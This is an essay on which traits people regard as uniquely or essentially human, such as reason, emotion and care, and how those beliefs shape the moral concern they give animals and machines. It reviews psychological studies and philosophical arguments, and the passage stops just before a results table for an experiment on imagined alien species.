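# Which capacities people count as distinctively human, and how this shapes the moral status they give to animals and AI

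## The question and the terms it needs

People have at various times called capacities such as reason, language, culture, love and a sense of right and wrong distinctively human. These beliefs affect how people treat other beings. Someone who thinks only humans reason may conclude that only humans matter morally, or that humans matter most, and may reconsider after learning that an ape plans ahead or that a computer program writes a passable essay. Psychologists study these beliefs by asking people to rate traits, animals and machines. Such surveys can show what most people believe, but not whether they are right. Philosophers ask whether the capacities justify the moral conclusions people draw from them.

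### Two animals

In 2018 an orca known as Tahlequah carried her dead calf for 17 days and 1,000 miles across the Salish Sea, off the Pacific coast of North America. In 2024 she lost another calf and held on to its body for at least 11 days. Researchers described her reaction to both losses as grief, as Kate Wong reports in Scientific American's *Humans Aren’t as Special as We Once Thought* (2025).

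The second animal is Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow at Oxford University. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes an experiment that tested whether Betty and a male crow would choose a hooked wire or a straight one to get food from a small bucket at the bottom of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial, the male removed the hooked wire, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket. The researchers then ran new trials with only straight wire. In ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, usually after trying the straight wire for about fifteen seconds. The male got the food once, without bending the wire. Betty had used hooks before, but she had never seen anyone bend a wire, and her only experience of pliable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier.

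Tahlequah's behaviour is a display of care, meaning behaviour that observers read as concern for another, such as comforting, tending or mourning. Betty's is a display of intelligence, meaning behaviour that observers read as thinking. Both definitions mention observers because the reading can change while the behaviour stays the same. Fourteen years after Betty's hook, biologists gave wild-caught crows their preferred plant material and food hidden in logs. Some of the birds bent their twig tools much as Betty had bent her wire, though the task did not require a bent tool. The University of St Andrews' *Tool-bending birds prompt 'clever crow' rethink* (2016) reports that Betty may therefore have followed a familiar routine, though the finding does not rule out understanding. However, another team found in 2009 that rooks, which are not known to use foraging tools in the wild, could also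 bend wire into hooks, and a toolmaking routine is a less obvious explanation for them. People likewise interpreted Tahlequah's carrying as grief.

People can easily confuse whether an animal's behaviour makes it seem more human with whether the behaviour makes harming it seem worse. In 1960, when the accepted view was that only humans made tools, Jane Goodall watched a chimpanzee fish termites out of a nest with blades of grass and twigs. Her mentor Louis Leakey replied that scientists must now "redefine tool, redefine man, or accept chimpanzees as human." All three options concern how to draw categories, and a person could accept any of them without deciding whether it is wrong to cage a chimpanzee. Betty's hook similarly makes crows seem closer to human toolmakers, but it is poor evidence about what a crow feels. Someone who saw nothing wrong with shooting crows could admire the hook without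 changing their mind.

The two answers can also differ in the other direction. Scientific American describes laboratory zebra fish that normally prefer a tank with pebbles and plants to a barren one. After an injection that causes discomfort, they leave it for a barren tank with a painkiller in the water. Few people would think this makes the fish more human, but it bears directly on whether injuring a fish is wrong. With Tahlequah, both answers are likely to be yes, and we cannot tell from the story alone whether readers are moved because her mourning looks like ours or because it reveals a way she can be hurt.

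### Mattering, and being thought to matter

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. Some authors call this moral standing or moral considerability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering people have some moral reason to avoid for the animal's own sake, regardless of the consequences for others. According to *Moral Status*, a being has moral status if and only if it has interests and moral agents have obligations, based on those interests, about how they treat it. Cars and paintings have no interests because nothing can go well or badly for them, so someone who scratches a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour and not the car.

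People may treat a being well without granting it moral status. Immanuel Kant held that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work violates no duty to the dog. Kant still condemned the shooting, because it damages the man's own humanity and because cruelty to animals makes people harsher toward one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* objects that this view misses the wrong done to the victim itself. But people can still hold it, so a law or habit that protects animals does not by itself show that anyone thinks animals matter for their own sake.

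Philosophers also disagree about what people owe a being with moral status. Utilitarians judge actions by the total welfare they produce, so for them a being has moral status when its pleasures and pains must be counted in that total. Many others hold that moral status gives people reasons to act for the being's sake, and that these reasons can hold even when acting against them would produce more total welfare. Some of these philosophers think moral status comes in degrees, the highest being full moral status. On their view, the reason not to kill a person in a medical experiment is much stronger than any reason not to kill a rabbit.

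Harming one being can be worse than harming another even when the two have equal moral status. It might be worse for a father to kill his own child than a stranger's, though both children have the same status. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both argue that death is a much smaller loss for most animals than for an ordinary adult human. That would be a strong reason to save the human first even if the two had equal status. The answers to any study that asks people how bad it would be to hurt an orca or a trout are ambiguous in the same way. A participant who answers that hurting the orca is worse may think the orca has higher status, or may just think it has more to lose.

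Moral concern is the weight an observer actually gives to a being's interests. It is a fact about the observer, so psychologists can measure it without judging what the being is owed. The clearest gaps between concern and status come from past societies, which routinely denied full moral status, or any, to foreigners, racial minorities, women and disabled people. Almost everyone would now say that these people mattered no less than anyone else at the time, and that their societies gave their interests too little weight.

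A moral patient is a being that someone can wrong. A moral agent is a being that can be held responsible for what it does. Most adults are both, but a newborn baby is only a patient, so a being can have moral claims on others without recognising such claims itself. Gray and Wegner (2009) observe in *Moral Typecasting* that people treat both properties as matters of degree. They hold an adult responsible for harm or help more often than they do a child, and see the child as more vulnerable to harm. If Tahlequah has moral status, she is a patient, whether or not she can be held responsible for her conduct.

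Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and research on zebrafish is a typical source of evidence for it. Jeremy Bentham made it the test of who counts morally when he wrote in the 1780s that the question about animals is not whether they can reason or talk, but "Can they suffer?" Speciesism is giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. A person is speciesist in this sense if they would forbid a painful experiment on a dog but permit it on a pig, while believing that both would suffer equally and differ in no other relevant way. If their reason were that pigs feel less pain, they would be judging by sentience and might be mistaken about pigs. Richard Ryder coined the word in the 1970s, while campaigning in Oxford, for a prejudice he thought similar to racism, and Peter Singer popularised it. Used as a plain description, the word leaves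 open whether the preference can be defended.

The last two terms, agency and experience, describe the minds that people perceive in others. In a 2007 study, Gray, Gray and Wegner had participants judge the mental qualities of a range of beings, among them a human fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl and an adult, and concluded that the judgements fell along these two dimensions. Agency is the perceived ability to think, plan and act, and experience is the perceived ability to feel, from hunger to joy. Betty's hook should raise a crow's rating on agency, and Tahlequah's mourning should raise an orca's rating on experience. Agency in this sense is different from moral agency, since a crow can plan without being answerable for anything. An abstract that Bownds (2017) reproduced on his blog reports four later studies that instead found three groups of capacities, relating to the body, the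 heart and the mind, each of which mixed agency with experience. The two terms are still useful, and most of the work on moral concern relies on them, but people may not ordinarily think about minds in this way.

### Unique, essential, morally important

When people call a capacity human, they may mean that no other animal has it, that it is essential to being human, or that it makes its possessor matter morally. None of these claims logically implies another, and each is true of some capacities for which the other two are false.

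The psychologist Nick Haslam and his colleagues separate traits thought unique to humans from traits thought essential to them. According to In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, which describes their work, people regard politeness as unique to humans but not as part of human nature. It would also be odd to say that a rude person has a weaker claim against being hurt. People see curiosity the opposite way, as a basic part of being human that they readily grant to other animals. Haslam, in *Dehumanization* (2006), compares it to the wings of birds, which are central to what a bird is but don't reliably distinguish birds, since other creatures have wings too. Curiosity also has little bearing on a person's moral claims, since an incurious person has as much right not to be hit as a curious one.

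The capacity to feel pain is the best candidate for a capacity that is morally important but neither unique to humans nor essential to being human. It is plainly not unique to humans. Whether it is essential is less clear. Many people would call pain part of the human condition, but a few people are born unable to feel it, and they are still human. The moral argument does not depend on the answer. If pain gives others a reason not to cause it, that reason also applies to a zebrafish that feels pain, even if it has almost nothing else in common with humans.

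The claims also require different kinds of evidence. One well-observed animal can refute a claim of uniqueness, and fieldwork has cast doubt on such claims. People have proposed lasting family ties, solving social problems, expressing emotion, using language and even starting wars as marks of humanity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds none of them uncontroversially unique. It notes, for example, that meerkats stay with sick or injured relatives even when this endangers them. Such discoveries don't refute a claim that a capacity is essential to humans. Curiosity, for instance, can be essential to human life even though rats are curious too. Observing animals also can't settle by itself whether a capacity is morally important, because that requires an argument about why the capacity should count.

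Much reasoning about humans and animals moves from a claim about which capacities are uniquely human to a claim about moral status, without arguing for the step. *Science and Speciesism* recounts that the Western tradition assumed humans have a morally superior status and pointed to reasoning, language or moral self-understanding as the ground. Even if only humans have these capacities, it takes a further premise to conclude that humans matter more. Arguments in favour of animals can skip the same step, for example by reasoning that orcas deserve something like human treatment because they mourn and mourning was thought to be uniquely human. The conclusion may be true, but it needs a reason why the capacity to mourn matters, and that reason would be just as good if nobody had ever thought mourning unique to humans.

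### Animals on one side, machines on the other

Which capacities people think of as human also seems to depend on what they compare humans with. In *The Second Self*, first published in 1984, Sherry Turkle described such a change among children she watched and interviewed as they played with early computers and electronic toys. Children had traditionally worked out what was special about people by comparing them with the family's dogs, cats and horses, which made speech and reason stand out. Computers seemed smart too, so the older children said instead that machines think but do not love or hate (Turkle 2005, the later edition). David, a twelve-year-old programmer, expected computers as smart as people to take over many jobs and leave people to run the restaurants, taste the food, have families and love each other. Many adults of the period similarly placed the essence of human nature in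 emotion, intuition, spontaneity and soul.

Decades later, the psychologist Benoît Monin made much the same observation to Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*. When comparing ourselves with animals, he said, "we pointed to our use of language, reason, and logic", and he asked what happens when a phone is better at these things. That question led to his experiments with Erik Santoro, which found that people who read about advances in AI rate traits they think AI lacks as more essential to being human.

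Together, these remarks suggest that people point to reason and language to distinguish themselves from animals, and to feeling and relationships to distinguish themselves from machines. So far this is a hypothesis. The children Turkle quotes are talking about machines, and Turkle herself adds the comparison with pets, which she presents as the traditional view. Not all of the children drew the line at feeling. The youngest often took a toy's apparent emotions as a sign that it was alive and like a person. Some older ones pointed to originality, or to the fact that people think up their own ideas while programmers put ideas into computers. Monin's remark about animals is a generalisation about intellectual history, made in an interview.

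If the pattern is real, people set themselves apart from a chatbot by feelings and attachments that the orca Tahlequah appears to share, and from Tahlequah by reasoning that the chatbot appears to do well. Someone whose moral concern followed whatever currently seemed most human would then have grounds to care more about orcas as computers improved, even though nothing about orcas had changed. Whether anyone's concern actually shifts this way is an empirical question, and it depends first on which traits people pick out as human when researchers ask them directly.

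## Which traits people say are human

To find out which traits people consider human, researchers either ask participants to write down whatever they think characterises humans or give them a list of traits and ask how human each one is. Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his collaborators ran early listing studies because they suspected that people credit their own nation or ethnic group with more humanity than they grant to others. To test that, they first had to find out what people take humanity to be. *The emotional side of prejudice* (Leyens, Paladino and colleagues, 2000) drew on lists from Spanish and French-speaking Belgian students. More than half of each sample gave priority to intelligence (including reasoning and thinking), emotions such as love and regret, and the ability to communicate through language.

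People regard only some emotions as distinctively human. Emotion scientists often separate primary emotions, which animals have too, from secondary emotions, which they ascribe to humans. *Dimensions of "uniquely" and "non-uniquely" human emotions* (Demoulin, Leyens and colleagues, 2004) examined whether ordinary people make the same distinction, and on what basis. People usually see happiness, fear and anger as shared with animals, and nostalgia, embarrassment and admiration as uniquely human. According to Haslam's review of the results, people think uniquely human emotions involve more thought, arise from within the person rather than from the surroundings, appear late in childhood and reveal something about a person's morals. Mourning seems to fit this description better than fear does, which may be one reason Tahlequah's behaviour struck people as so human.

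Leyens's group went on to study mainly emotions because, as *“They” are Less Human than “We” are* (2006) explains, other researchers had already shown in detail how people discriminate by intelligence and language. Later work on humanness therefore emphasizes emotion because it had been studied less, and this emphasis isn't evidence that the students thought emotion more human than reason.

### Two ratings that come apart

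A student who lists "love" as a human trait may mean that only humans love, or that a life without love would hardly be a human one. Nick Haslam and his colleagues asked about these two meanings separately. Their participants rated eighty personality traits on whether each was "exclusively or uniquely human: it does not apply to other species", and on whether it was "an aspect of human nature". In all three of the group's studies, the traits' average ratings on the two questions were either unrelated or negatively related, which suggests that people have more than one idea of humanness.

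Uniquely human traits are those that scored high on the first question, and core human traits are those that scored high on the second. A trait can belong to either group, both or neither. In the examples In-Mind gives, people consider politeness unique but not core, curiosity core but not unique, imagination both, and timidity neither.

In the longer lists, participants rated "analytical", "artistic" and "idealistic" as uniquely human, but also, more surprisingly, "talkative", "conservative" and "absentminded". The core traits included "ambitious", "determined", "emotional", "passionate" and "sociable". When Haslam's group asked further questions about the same traits, participants said that core traits are common, exist in every culture and appear early in life, while uniquely human traits are less common, vary more between cultures and develop later. They also regarded core traits, but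 not uniquely human ones, as deep-seated causes of what a person does.

According to the participants, the traits that separate humans from animals vary among humans. Infants have few of them, and boorish adults may never acquire many. These traits are therefore an awkward basis for any status that all humans are supposed to share, though nothing suggests that the participants had such a status in mind when they answered the questionnaire.

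### Where care and intelligence fall

Rationality, higher cognition, refinement and civility are among the clearest examples of traits people consider unique to humans. Warmth and emotion are among the clearest examples of traits they consider essential to being human, whether or not other animals share them. Intelligence and care each include traits of both kinds.

Intelligence includes curiosity and imagination as well as analysis. Haslam groups curiosity and flexibility under "cognitive openness", which people treat as part of human nature, and separates it from cognitive sophistication, which people treat as uniquely human. Observers who think Betty the crow worked out what shape of hook she needed are crediting her with the sophistication people usually reserve for humans, while those who think she fiddled with the wire until something happened are crediting her with curiosity, which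 people readily grant to animals.

Care is split more sharply between the two lists, with moral sensibility on the unique list and warmth on the core list. The psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Naomi Struch proposed that people see helpfulness, forgiveness and a concern for equality as proof that humans have risen above their animal nature, but see the pursuit of pleasure as something animals share. Haslam replies in his review that when researchers ask, people judge prosocial characteristics to be aspects of human nature. Both claims could be true of different parts of care. An orca that stays beside an injured companion may seem affectionate, which would surprise few people. An observer who thinks she stays because she feels she ought to is crediting her with a moral sense, which most people think only humans have.

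### Animals, robots and angels

Haslam's model also predicts that people seen as low in uniquely human traits will seem like animals, and people seen as low in core traits will seem like machines. Stephen Loughnan and Haslam tested this with a timed association task, which measures how readily people connect one category with another. Participants associated artists with core traits and with animals, and businesspeople with uniquely human traits and with automata. They also associated uniquely human traits more with automata than with animals, and core traits more with animals than with automata.

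In *Subhuman, Inhuman, and Superhuman* (2008), Caterina Suitner, Haslam and their colleagues asked people in Australia, China and Italy which mental capacities distinguish humans from animals, robots and supernatural beings. The pattern was similar in all three countries. People thought animals lacked higher cognitive powers and refined emotion but had keener perception than humans. They thought robots mainly lacked emotion and desire, and that supernatural beings exceeded humans in both thought and perception.

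In a small study, *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) had thirty people rate sixty traits by comparing humans with three alternatives: other species, robots and angels. Scores ran from −50 (the trait belongs only to the alternative) to +50 (it belongs only to humans), and a score near zero meant that it applied about equally to both. The average scores for some of the traits most relevant to care and intelligence were as follows.

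| Trait | Humans against other species | Humans against robots | Humans against angels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | 29.8 | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| Rational | 23.3 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Curious | 0.6 | 32.2 | 26.4 |
| Moral | 27.1 | 33.1 | −1.0 |
| Emotional | 22.2 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| Kind | 10.4 | 34.3 | −13.4 |
| Warm | 5.8 | 37.6 | −2.4 |
| Helpful | 7.5 | −5.8 | −9.4 |

With so few raters, most of these averages are uncertain by several points, but chance is unlikely to explain the large shifts. In these ratings, rationality distinguishes humans from animals but not from robots, while warmth distinguishes them from robots but not from animals. Turkle's children and Monin's remark suggested the same pattern, which appears here in answers to a direct question.

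Two traits do not fit this pattern. Morality separates humans from animals and robots about equally well. Emotion is the trait that most strongly separates humans from robots, but it also scores almost as high as rationality in comparisons with animals. The word "emotional" may have made some raters think of secondary emotions such as regret, or of people who cry at films. Whatever the reason, people point to feeling when they compare themselves with animals as well as with machines. Raters also thought robots at least as helpful as humans but much less kind, so they evidently did not take useful behaviour as a sign of concern.

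Haslam's definitions are still in use. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) includes them in a framework for research on robots. It defines uniquely human characteristics as those that distinguish humans "from animals or automata" and lists rationality among the examples. The ratings above suggest that this definition combines the comparison with animals and the comparison with automata, which people keep separate. Those ratings predate the spread of chatbots. Santoro and Monin later used a list of 20 traits to test whether news about AI changes such ratings.

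### The minds people want to spare

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked participants whether they would mind hurting something, which none of the studies described so far did. Their survey, which produced the terms agency and experience, collected 2,399 completed questionnaires from 2,040 people on a public website. Each questionnaire contained a single question, such as which of two characters is more able to feel pain, repeated for every possible pair of thirteen characters: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, the respondent, a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Eighteen versions of the questionnaire covered mental capacities, and six covered personal judgements, including which character the respondent liked more.

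The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. One group, which they named experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities. A second group, which they named agency, included self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation and agency for 8 per cent, so a character who scored high on one capacity usually scored high on most of the others. One exception was God, whom respondents rated very high on agency and very low on experience.

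The small second dimension matters because the two kinds of capacity went with different moral judgements. When respondents judged which character it would be more painful for them to harm, their answers across the thirteen characters correlated strongly with experience (0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match) and weakly with agency (0.26). When they judged which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death, the correlations were 0.82 for agency and 0.22 for experience. Gray and colleagues connect experience with being a moral patient and agency with being a moral agent.

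When choosing which characters to save from destruction or make happy, respondents preferred those with more experience and more agency. The wish to rescue a being thus seems to depend on more capacities than the wish not to hurt it. This may be because people think a being that remembers and plans loses more when it dies, though respondents were not asked for their reasons.

In the survey's detailed results, ratings of the capacity to understand how others feel were associated mainly with agency, as were ratings of the capacity to tell right from wrong and try to do the right thing. Seeing an animal comfort another might therefore raise people's ratings of its agency more than of its experience, because comforting requires it to notice what the other feels. Mourning is a clearer sign that the animal itself can be hurt. If the survey's correlations hold for such cases, the mourning animal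 should arouse a stronger wish to spare it, even though both animals display care.

Those correlations are limited evidence because they come from only thirteen characters, three of them animals. The characters also differed in much besides their minds. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) reproduces the descriptions that respondents read. The dog was named Charlie and called "a beloved member of the Graham family", while the frog had no name and its description mentioned ponds. Respondents who found it more painful to harm Charlie may have been thinking of his fear, or of the Grahams. Respondents also rated how painful the harm would be for them, rather than how wrong it would be.

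Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, found that people group mental capacities into body, heart and mind, and they consider the division into agency and experience premature. Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers compared. Gray and colleagues averaged the ratings for each character and looked for the dimensions on which characters such as a frog, a girl and God differ. This is a good way to learn how people rank beings, but it doesn't necessarily show which capacities they think belong together within a single mind. Some capacities were also hard to place in their results, since consciousness, pride and personality went with experience only slightly more than with agency.

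In-Mind describes agency and experience as very similar to Haslam's two senses of humanness. The match is loose, since hunger heads the list for experience while Haslam's core traits are mostly matters of personality, such as warmth and passion. *Blaming, praising, and protecting our humanity* (Bastian, Laham and colleagues, 2011) examined whether seeing someone as less human in one sense has different moral effects from seeing them as less human in the other. Its two studies of how people judge other people and groups distinguished being worth moral concern from being an agent and from being responsible. Subtle differences in how human someone seemed affected whether participants blamed them, praised them, or thought them worthy of concern and rehabilitation, and particular human characteristics went with particular judgements. As in the mind survey, no single quantity of humanness determined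 all of these responses. However, the studies covered only judgements of humans, and even a person who receives less sympathy for seeming cold starts with more protection than most people would give a pig.

### Human, or just likeable

Enock and colleagues collected their trait ratings to challenge Haslam's model. Rational, civilised, warm and open-minded are all compliments, so someone who says a rival group has less of them might think its members are less than human, or might simply dislike them. Earlier studies could not distinguish between these two possibilities because participants had not rated traits such as jealous, selfish and corrupt. When Enock and colleagues added such traits, "cynical" ranked first and "corrupt" second among those that separated humans from other species in the ratings. When humans were compared with angels, almost all of the twenty most human traits were faults.

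The researchers then tested the two explanations against each other in seven experiments. In the first, shortly before the general election of December 2019, 130 UK residents rated supporters and opponents of Brexit on ten desirable and ten undesirable traits that earlier raters had considered equally human. If people deny humanity to their opponents, they should have given them lower scores on both sets. Instead they gave their own side higher scores for desirable traits such as being cultured and wise, and the other side higher scores for undesirable ones such as being corrupt and cruel. Overall, the two sides' scores did not differ significantly. Experiments on immigrants and criminals gave the same general result. Although participants did not withhold human traits from the opposing group, they did explicitly rate it as less evolved when they placed it on a row of silhouettes running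 from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human.

This is strong evidence against reading a low score for warmth or rationality as a denial of humanity, but weaker evidence against the finding that people have more than one idea of what is human. Haslam's uniquely human traits included absent-mindedness, and his core traits included undesirable emotional ones. In-Mind adds that people say they have more of the undesirable core traits than average, as when they excuse a mistake by saying they are only human. Enock and colleagues also argue that two questions produced two senses of humanness and that their three questions produced three. But all three of their questions ask for a comparison, while Haslam's question about human nature doesn't mention anything to compare humans with. Their results show how much the uniquely human traits depend on what humans are compared with, but cast less doubt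 on the core traits.

The objection also affects research on animals. An owner who rates her dog as warm and trusting may be reporting what she has observed, or she may be expressing affection. If her ratings predict how much she cares about dogs, affection could be causing both, and the traits she attributes to her dog may not contribute to her concern at all.

Ben Phillips, in *‘They’re Not True Humans’*, uses an ambiguity in the word "human" to explain a puzzle about atrocities. Perpetrators call their victims subhuman, but also call them criminals and traitors, terms people seriously apply only to humans. Phillips proposes that people use "human" in a biological sense, for members of the species *Homo sapiens*, and in a normative sense, for beings with a deep commitment to doing what is right. A perpetrator can then accept that the victims are biologically human but deny that they are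 human in the normative sense.

To test this, Phillips gave 413 participants a story about either a man or an alien, who was either a sadistic killer or so generous that he had donated an organ to save a life. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how natural it sounded to say that the character was biologically human but not a true human, or that he was not biologically human but was a true human. The first statement sounded more natural for the evil man (4.41) than for the evil alien (3.28), though the alien was plainly not biologically human. The second sounded more natural for the good alien (4.71) than for the good man (3.43). The differences are clear, but the higher scores are not far above the midpoint of 4, so participants found these statements only somewhat natural.

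Another of his experiments compares the traits on which Haslam's model relies. Each of 700 participants read about a man named Jim who completely lacked one trait, then rated how natural it sounded to say that he was not a true human. This sounded most natural when Jim lacked morals (4.03) or emotions (3.83), and the difference between the two was not significant. It sounded least natural when he lacked intelligence (about 2.75), and hardly more natural when he was irrational or was cold and avoided company. The traits that best distinguish humans from animals in the rating studies are therefore not the ones whose absence makes a person seem less truly human. Phillips gives the example of playing poker, which only humans do, although a person who can't play doesn't seem any less human. The result also separates two kinds of care again, since indifference to right and wrong affected the ratings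 much more than coldness towards others did.

The comparison was uneven, however, and may have understated the role of intelligence. The immoral Jim was a serial killer, while the cold one merely walked away from conversations. The Jims without intelligence or rationality needed care around the clock, and participants may have refused to call a severely disabled man less than human because it sounded cruel, whatever they thought about intelligence. A follow-up that varied morals and emotions together found a larger effect for morals and a small one for emotions.

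Phillips's normative sense of "human" also differs from moral status. He asked participants whether a killer was a true human, but not whether it would be acceptable to torture him. A person could say the killer is not a true human and still insist that he has rights. Likewise, people might call a morally good alien a true human, but that would not settle what they owe to aliens that are neither morally good nor bad, and most animals are neither.

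### Whose answers these are

Most of the people in these studies were young, Western or both. Respondents to the mind survey were 30 years old on average, 78 per cent were white and 70 per cent were Christian. *Attributing human uniqueness and human nature to cultural groups* (Bain, Park and colleagues, 2009) noted that research on the subject had not gone far beyond Western cultures, and compared Anglo-Australians with ethnic Chinese participants. Suitner and Haslam's three-country study gives some evidence that the broad contrast with animals and robots holds across countries, but people may agree on which capacities animals lack without everywhere regarding those capacities as central to being human.

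Psychologists have also asked 315 students in Australia, Italy and China to list the characteristics that came to mind when they thought about humans. Australians mentioned emotions and values more often than the Chinese students, who more often mentioned society, culture and work. These last three are not traits of individuals, so they could not appear in a list of personality traits. Australians and Italians rated the characteristics they had listed as more core than unique, while the Chinese students' ratings showed no such difference. Few students in any country mentioned morality, though it matters so much to Phillips's participants. Perhaps people take a sense of right and wrong for granted until someone describes a person who has none.

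Beliefs about animals also varied within the mind survey's mostly Western sample. Respondents with stronger religious beliefs saw less agency in the chimpanzee and the dog, and more in God. The researchers checked 234 differences, and these three were among the 23 that were significant. Chance alone would be expected to produce about half that many, so any single one needs confirmation.

A wider sample would still not show how people treat animals. Someone who is certain that only humans reason may be a vegetarian because they believe pigs suffer, and someone who thinks pigs are clever may eat them daily. Asking whether "other species" have a trait also groups chimpanzees with mosquitoes in one answer. The mind survey did ask about harm, but its characters differed in species, name, family and appearance as well as in what respondents thought they could feel. To find out whether a capacity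 itself changes how much people care, researchers have to describe the same creature to everyone and vary only whether it has that capacity.

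## Experiments that vary what an imagined creature can do

Invented species are better suited than real animals to testing which abilities matter morally, because people have only the description to go on. Researchers can tell one group that pigs plan ahead and another that they don't, but people already know what pigs look like, that people eat them and that they have a reputation for cleverness, so the second group may not believe what it reads. If descriptions of two invented creatures differ in a single ability and people protect one creature more than the other, the difference comes from that ability or from something people inferred from it.

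Researchers can also write stories about an invented alien species that reasons well but feels little, or the reverse. This lets them separate thinking from feeling, which mostly went together among the characters in the mind survey by Gray and colleagues.

### Monkeys, an alien race and a lone alien

In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) used stories about imagined creatures to test whether people give a creature more moral standing if it can think, independently of whether it can feel. They separately varied experience (the capacity to feel pain and pleasure) and agency (the complexity of a creature's cognition and lifestyle), then asked participants whether it would be acceptable to perform lethal experiments on the creatures.

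Theriault and Young (2014) describe in *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology* how the answers depended on what the creatures were. When the subjects were monkeys, their capacity for experience affected people's judgements and their agency did not, which agrees with the mind survey. When the subjects were the population of a newly discovered alien race, participants objected more to experiments on aliens with agency, and the aliens' capacity for experience made no difference. In a follow-up about a single alien, agency mattered again and experience had a small effect.

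Theriault and Young suggest that experience matters more when people judge an individual than when they judge a group. They cite research by Knobe and Prinz, whose participants thought it natural to say that a company believes something but not that it feels depressed. Other researchers later found students in Hong Kong more willing than Americans to say that groups have feelings, so the reluctance may be partly cultural. Theriault and Young's suggestion also doesn't explain why agency mattered for the lone alien.

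Familiarity may be part of the explanation. Most people already have settled views about how clever monkeys are, which a paragraph of text may not change, but the paragraph is all they know about the alien. The definition of agency may also matter. An alien race with a complex lifestyle sounds like a people with homes and customs that would be lost with it, so participants may have wanted to protect a civilisation rather than to reward intelligence. The mind survey's agency dimension did not cover lifestyle, so both studies' findings could be correct for what each measured.

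Sytsma and Machery conclude that people ordinarily judge moral status by two independent cues, and that this explains why philosophers disagree about its basis. Utilitarians such as Bentham and Singer base moral status on the capacity to suffer, while Kant based it on rationality. On Sytsma and Machery's explanation, each tradition built its theory on one of the two cues that everybody uses. The experiments make this explanation more plausible but can't confirm it, because the participants grew up in societies that both traditions helped to shape. Philosophers could therefore have influenced how the public judges moral status.

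Gray and Schein argued that people understand every moral wrong as an agent harming a patient, so people look for agency in the one who acts and experience in the one who suffers. This rival theory appeared in the same journal issue, which Phelan and Waytz (2012) introduce in *The Moral Cognition/Consciousness Connection*. Sytsma and Machery's aliens are a difficulty for the theory because they are plainly the victims in the story, yet their agency affected how wrong experimenting on them seemed.

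Sytsma and Machery also offer a historical example. In 1550 and 1551, scholars at Valladolid in Spain debated whether the Spanish could rightfully enslave the indigenous people of the Americas. Sepúlveda argued that these people were uncivilised, and Las Casas replied by describing their sophisticated societies, languages and laws. Their obvious capacity to suffer was not enough to settle the debate, and Las Casas expected evidence of their agency to help. But slavery raises the question of who may rule whom, and the ability to make laws is more relevant to that question than to whether it is wrong to hurt someone.

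It is less clear why agency should make people more protective. Theriault and Young propose that people feel bound to answer a rational being's complaints. Parents can overrule a child who complains that being made to eat broccoli is mistreatment, but they would owe another adult a reason. A scene in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* shows the limits of this idea. A cow bred to want to be eaten recommends parts of its own body to diners, and Arthur Dent, a human, is disgusted and asks for a green salad. If he cared only about respecting a rational creature's wishes, he would order the steak. Philosophers disagree about the moral status of a rational being with no welfare. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen treats such a being as a possible object of respect.

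### A fire on a distant planet

In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues asked about abilities much narrower than lifestyle or cognition. Scientists have tested most of these abilities in real animals. In three experiments, 652 English-speaking adults read that an expedition to another planet had found several alien species, all of which had two eyes and hand-like limbs and lived on space berries. The expedition's scientists had sorted the species into pairs that differed only in the ways described.

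The first experiment used eight pairs of imagined species, and the species in each pair differed in two ways. In five pairs the differences were in mental abilities, which the researchers took from a classification of animal consciousness by Birch, Schnell and Clayton. In the pair representing rich visual experience, both species could see and learn, but only one could distinguish very similar shades of red. That species could also connect a flash of light with a treat that came a second later, while the other could do so only if the treat came at once. In the pair representing self-awareness, one species rubbed dirt off its forehead after seeing it in a mirror, and hid when caught stealing food from its neighbours. The other ignored the mirror and stole without hiding.

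In the planning pair, one species saw berries in a locked box and picked out the right key the next day. It also saved unripe fruit until it was sweet. Another species could recognise by touch a fruit it had only seen in a picture. The fifth pair differed in the capacity closest to feeling. Both species had good and bad moods, liked sweet berries and disliked the cold, but only one would put up with more cold to get sweeter berries. The last three pairs differed in body size, in the arrangement of eyes and limbs, or in whether the aliens had red blood and DNA made of the same components as ours.

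For each pair, participants first described the difference in their own words. Then they read that a fire had trapped a group of each species and that the scientists could save only one group. After choosing which group to save, they rated how conscious each species was from 1 to 100. The researchers left "conscious" undefined because they wanted to know what people infer when they use the word in their own way.

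The sizes of the two groups depended on what earlier participants had chosen. Suppose the sharper-sighted species are called Geks and the others Rubs. The first participant in a chain chooses between saving 10 Geks and saving 10 Rubs. After that, the number of Geks stays at 10, while the number of Rubs rises by one whenever someone saves the Geks and falls by one whenever someone saves the Rubs. If the first participant saves the Geks, the second sees 11 Rubs, so saving the Geks now means losing one more life than necessary. If he saves them anyway, the third sees 12 Rubs, and if she thinks that is too many to lose and saves the Rubs, the fourth sees 11. When seven people in a chain of ten save the Geks and three save the Rubs, the chain ends at 14 Rubs (10 + 7 − 3). People who cared only about numbers would always save the larger group, so the number of Rubs would keep returning to 10.

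Fifty people took part in the first experiment, in five chains of ten. The table shows how much each difference raised the consciousness rating and where the chains ended on average.

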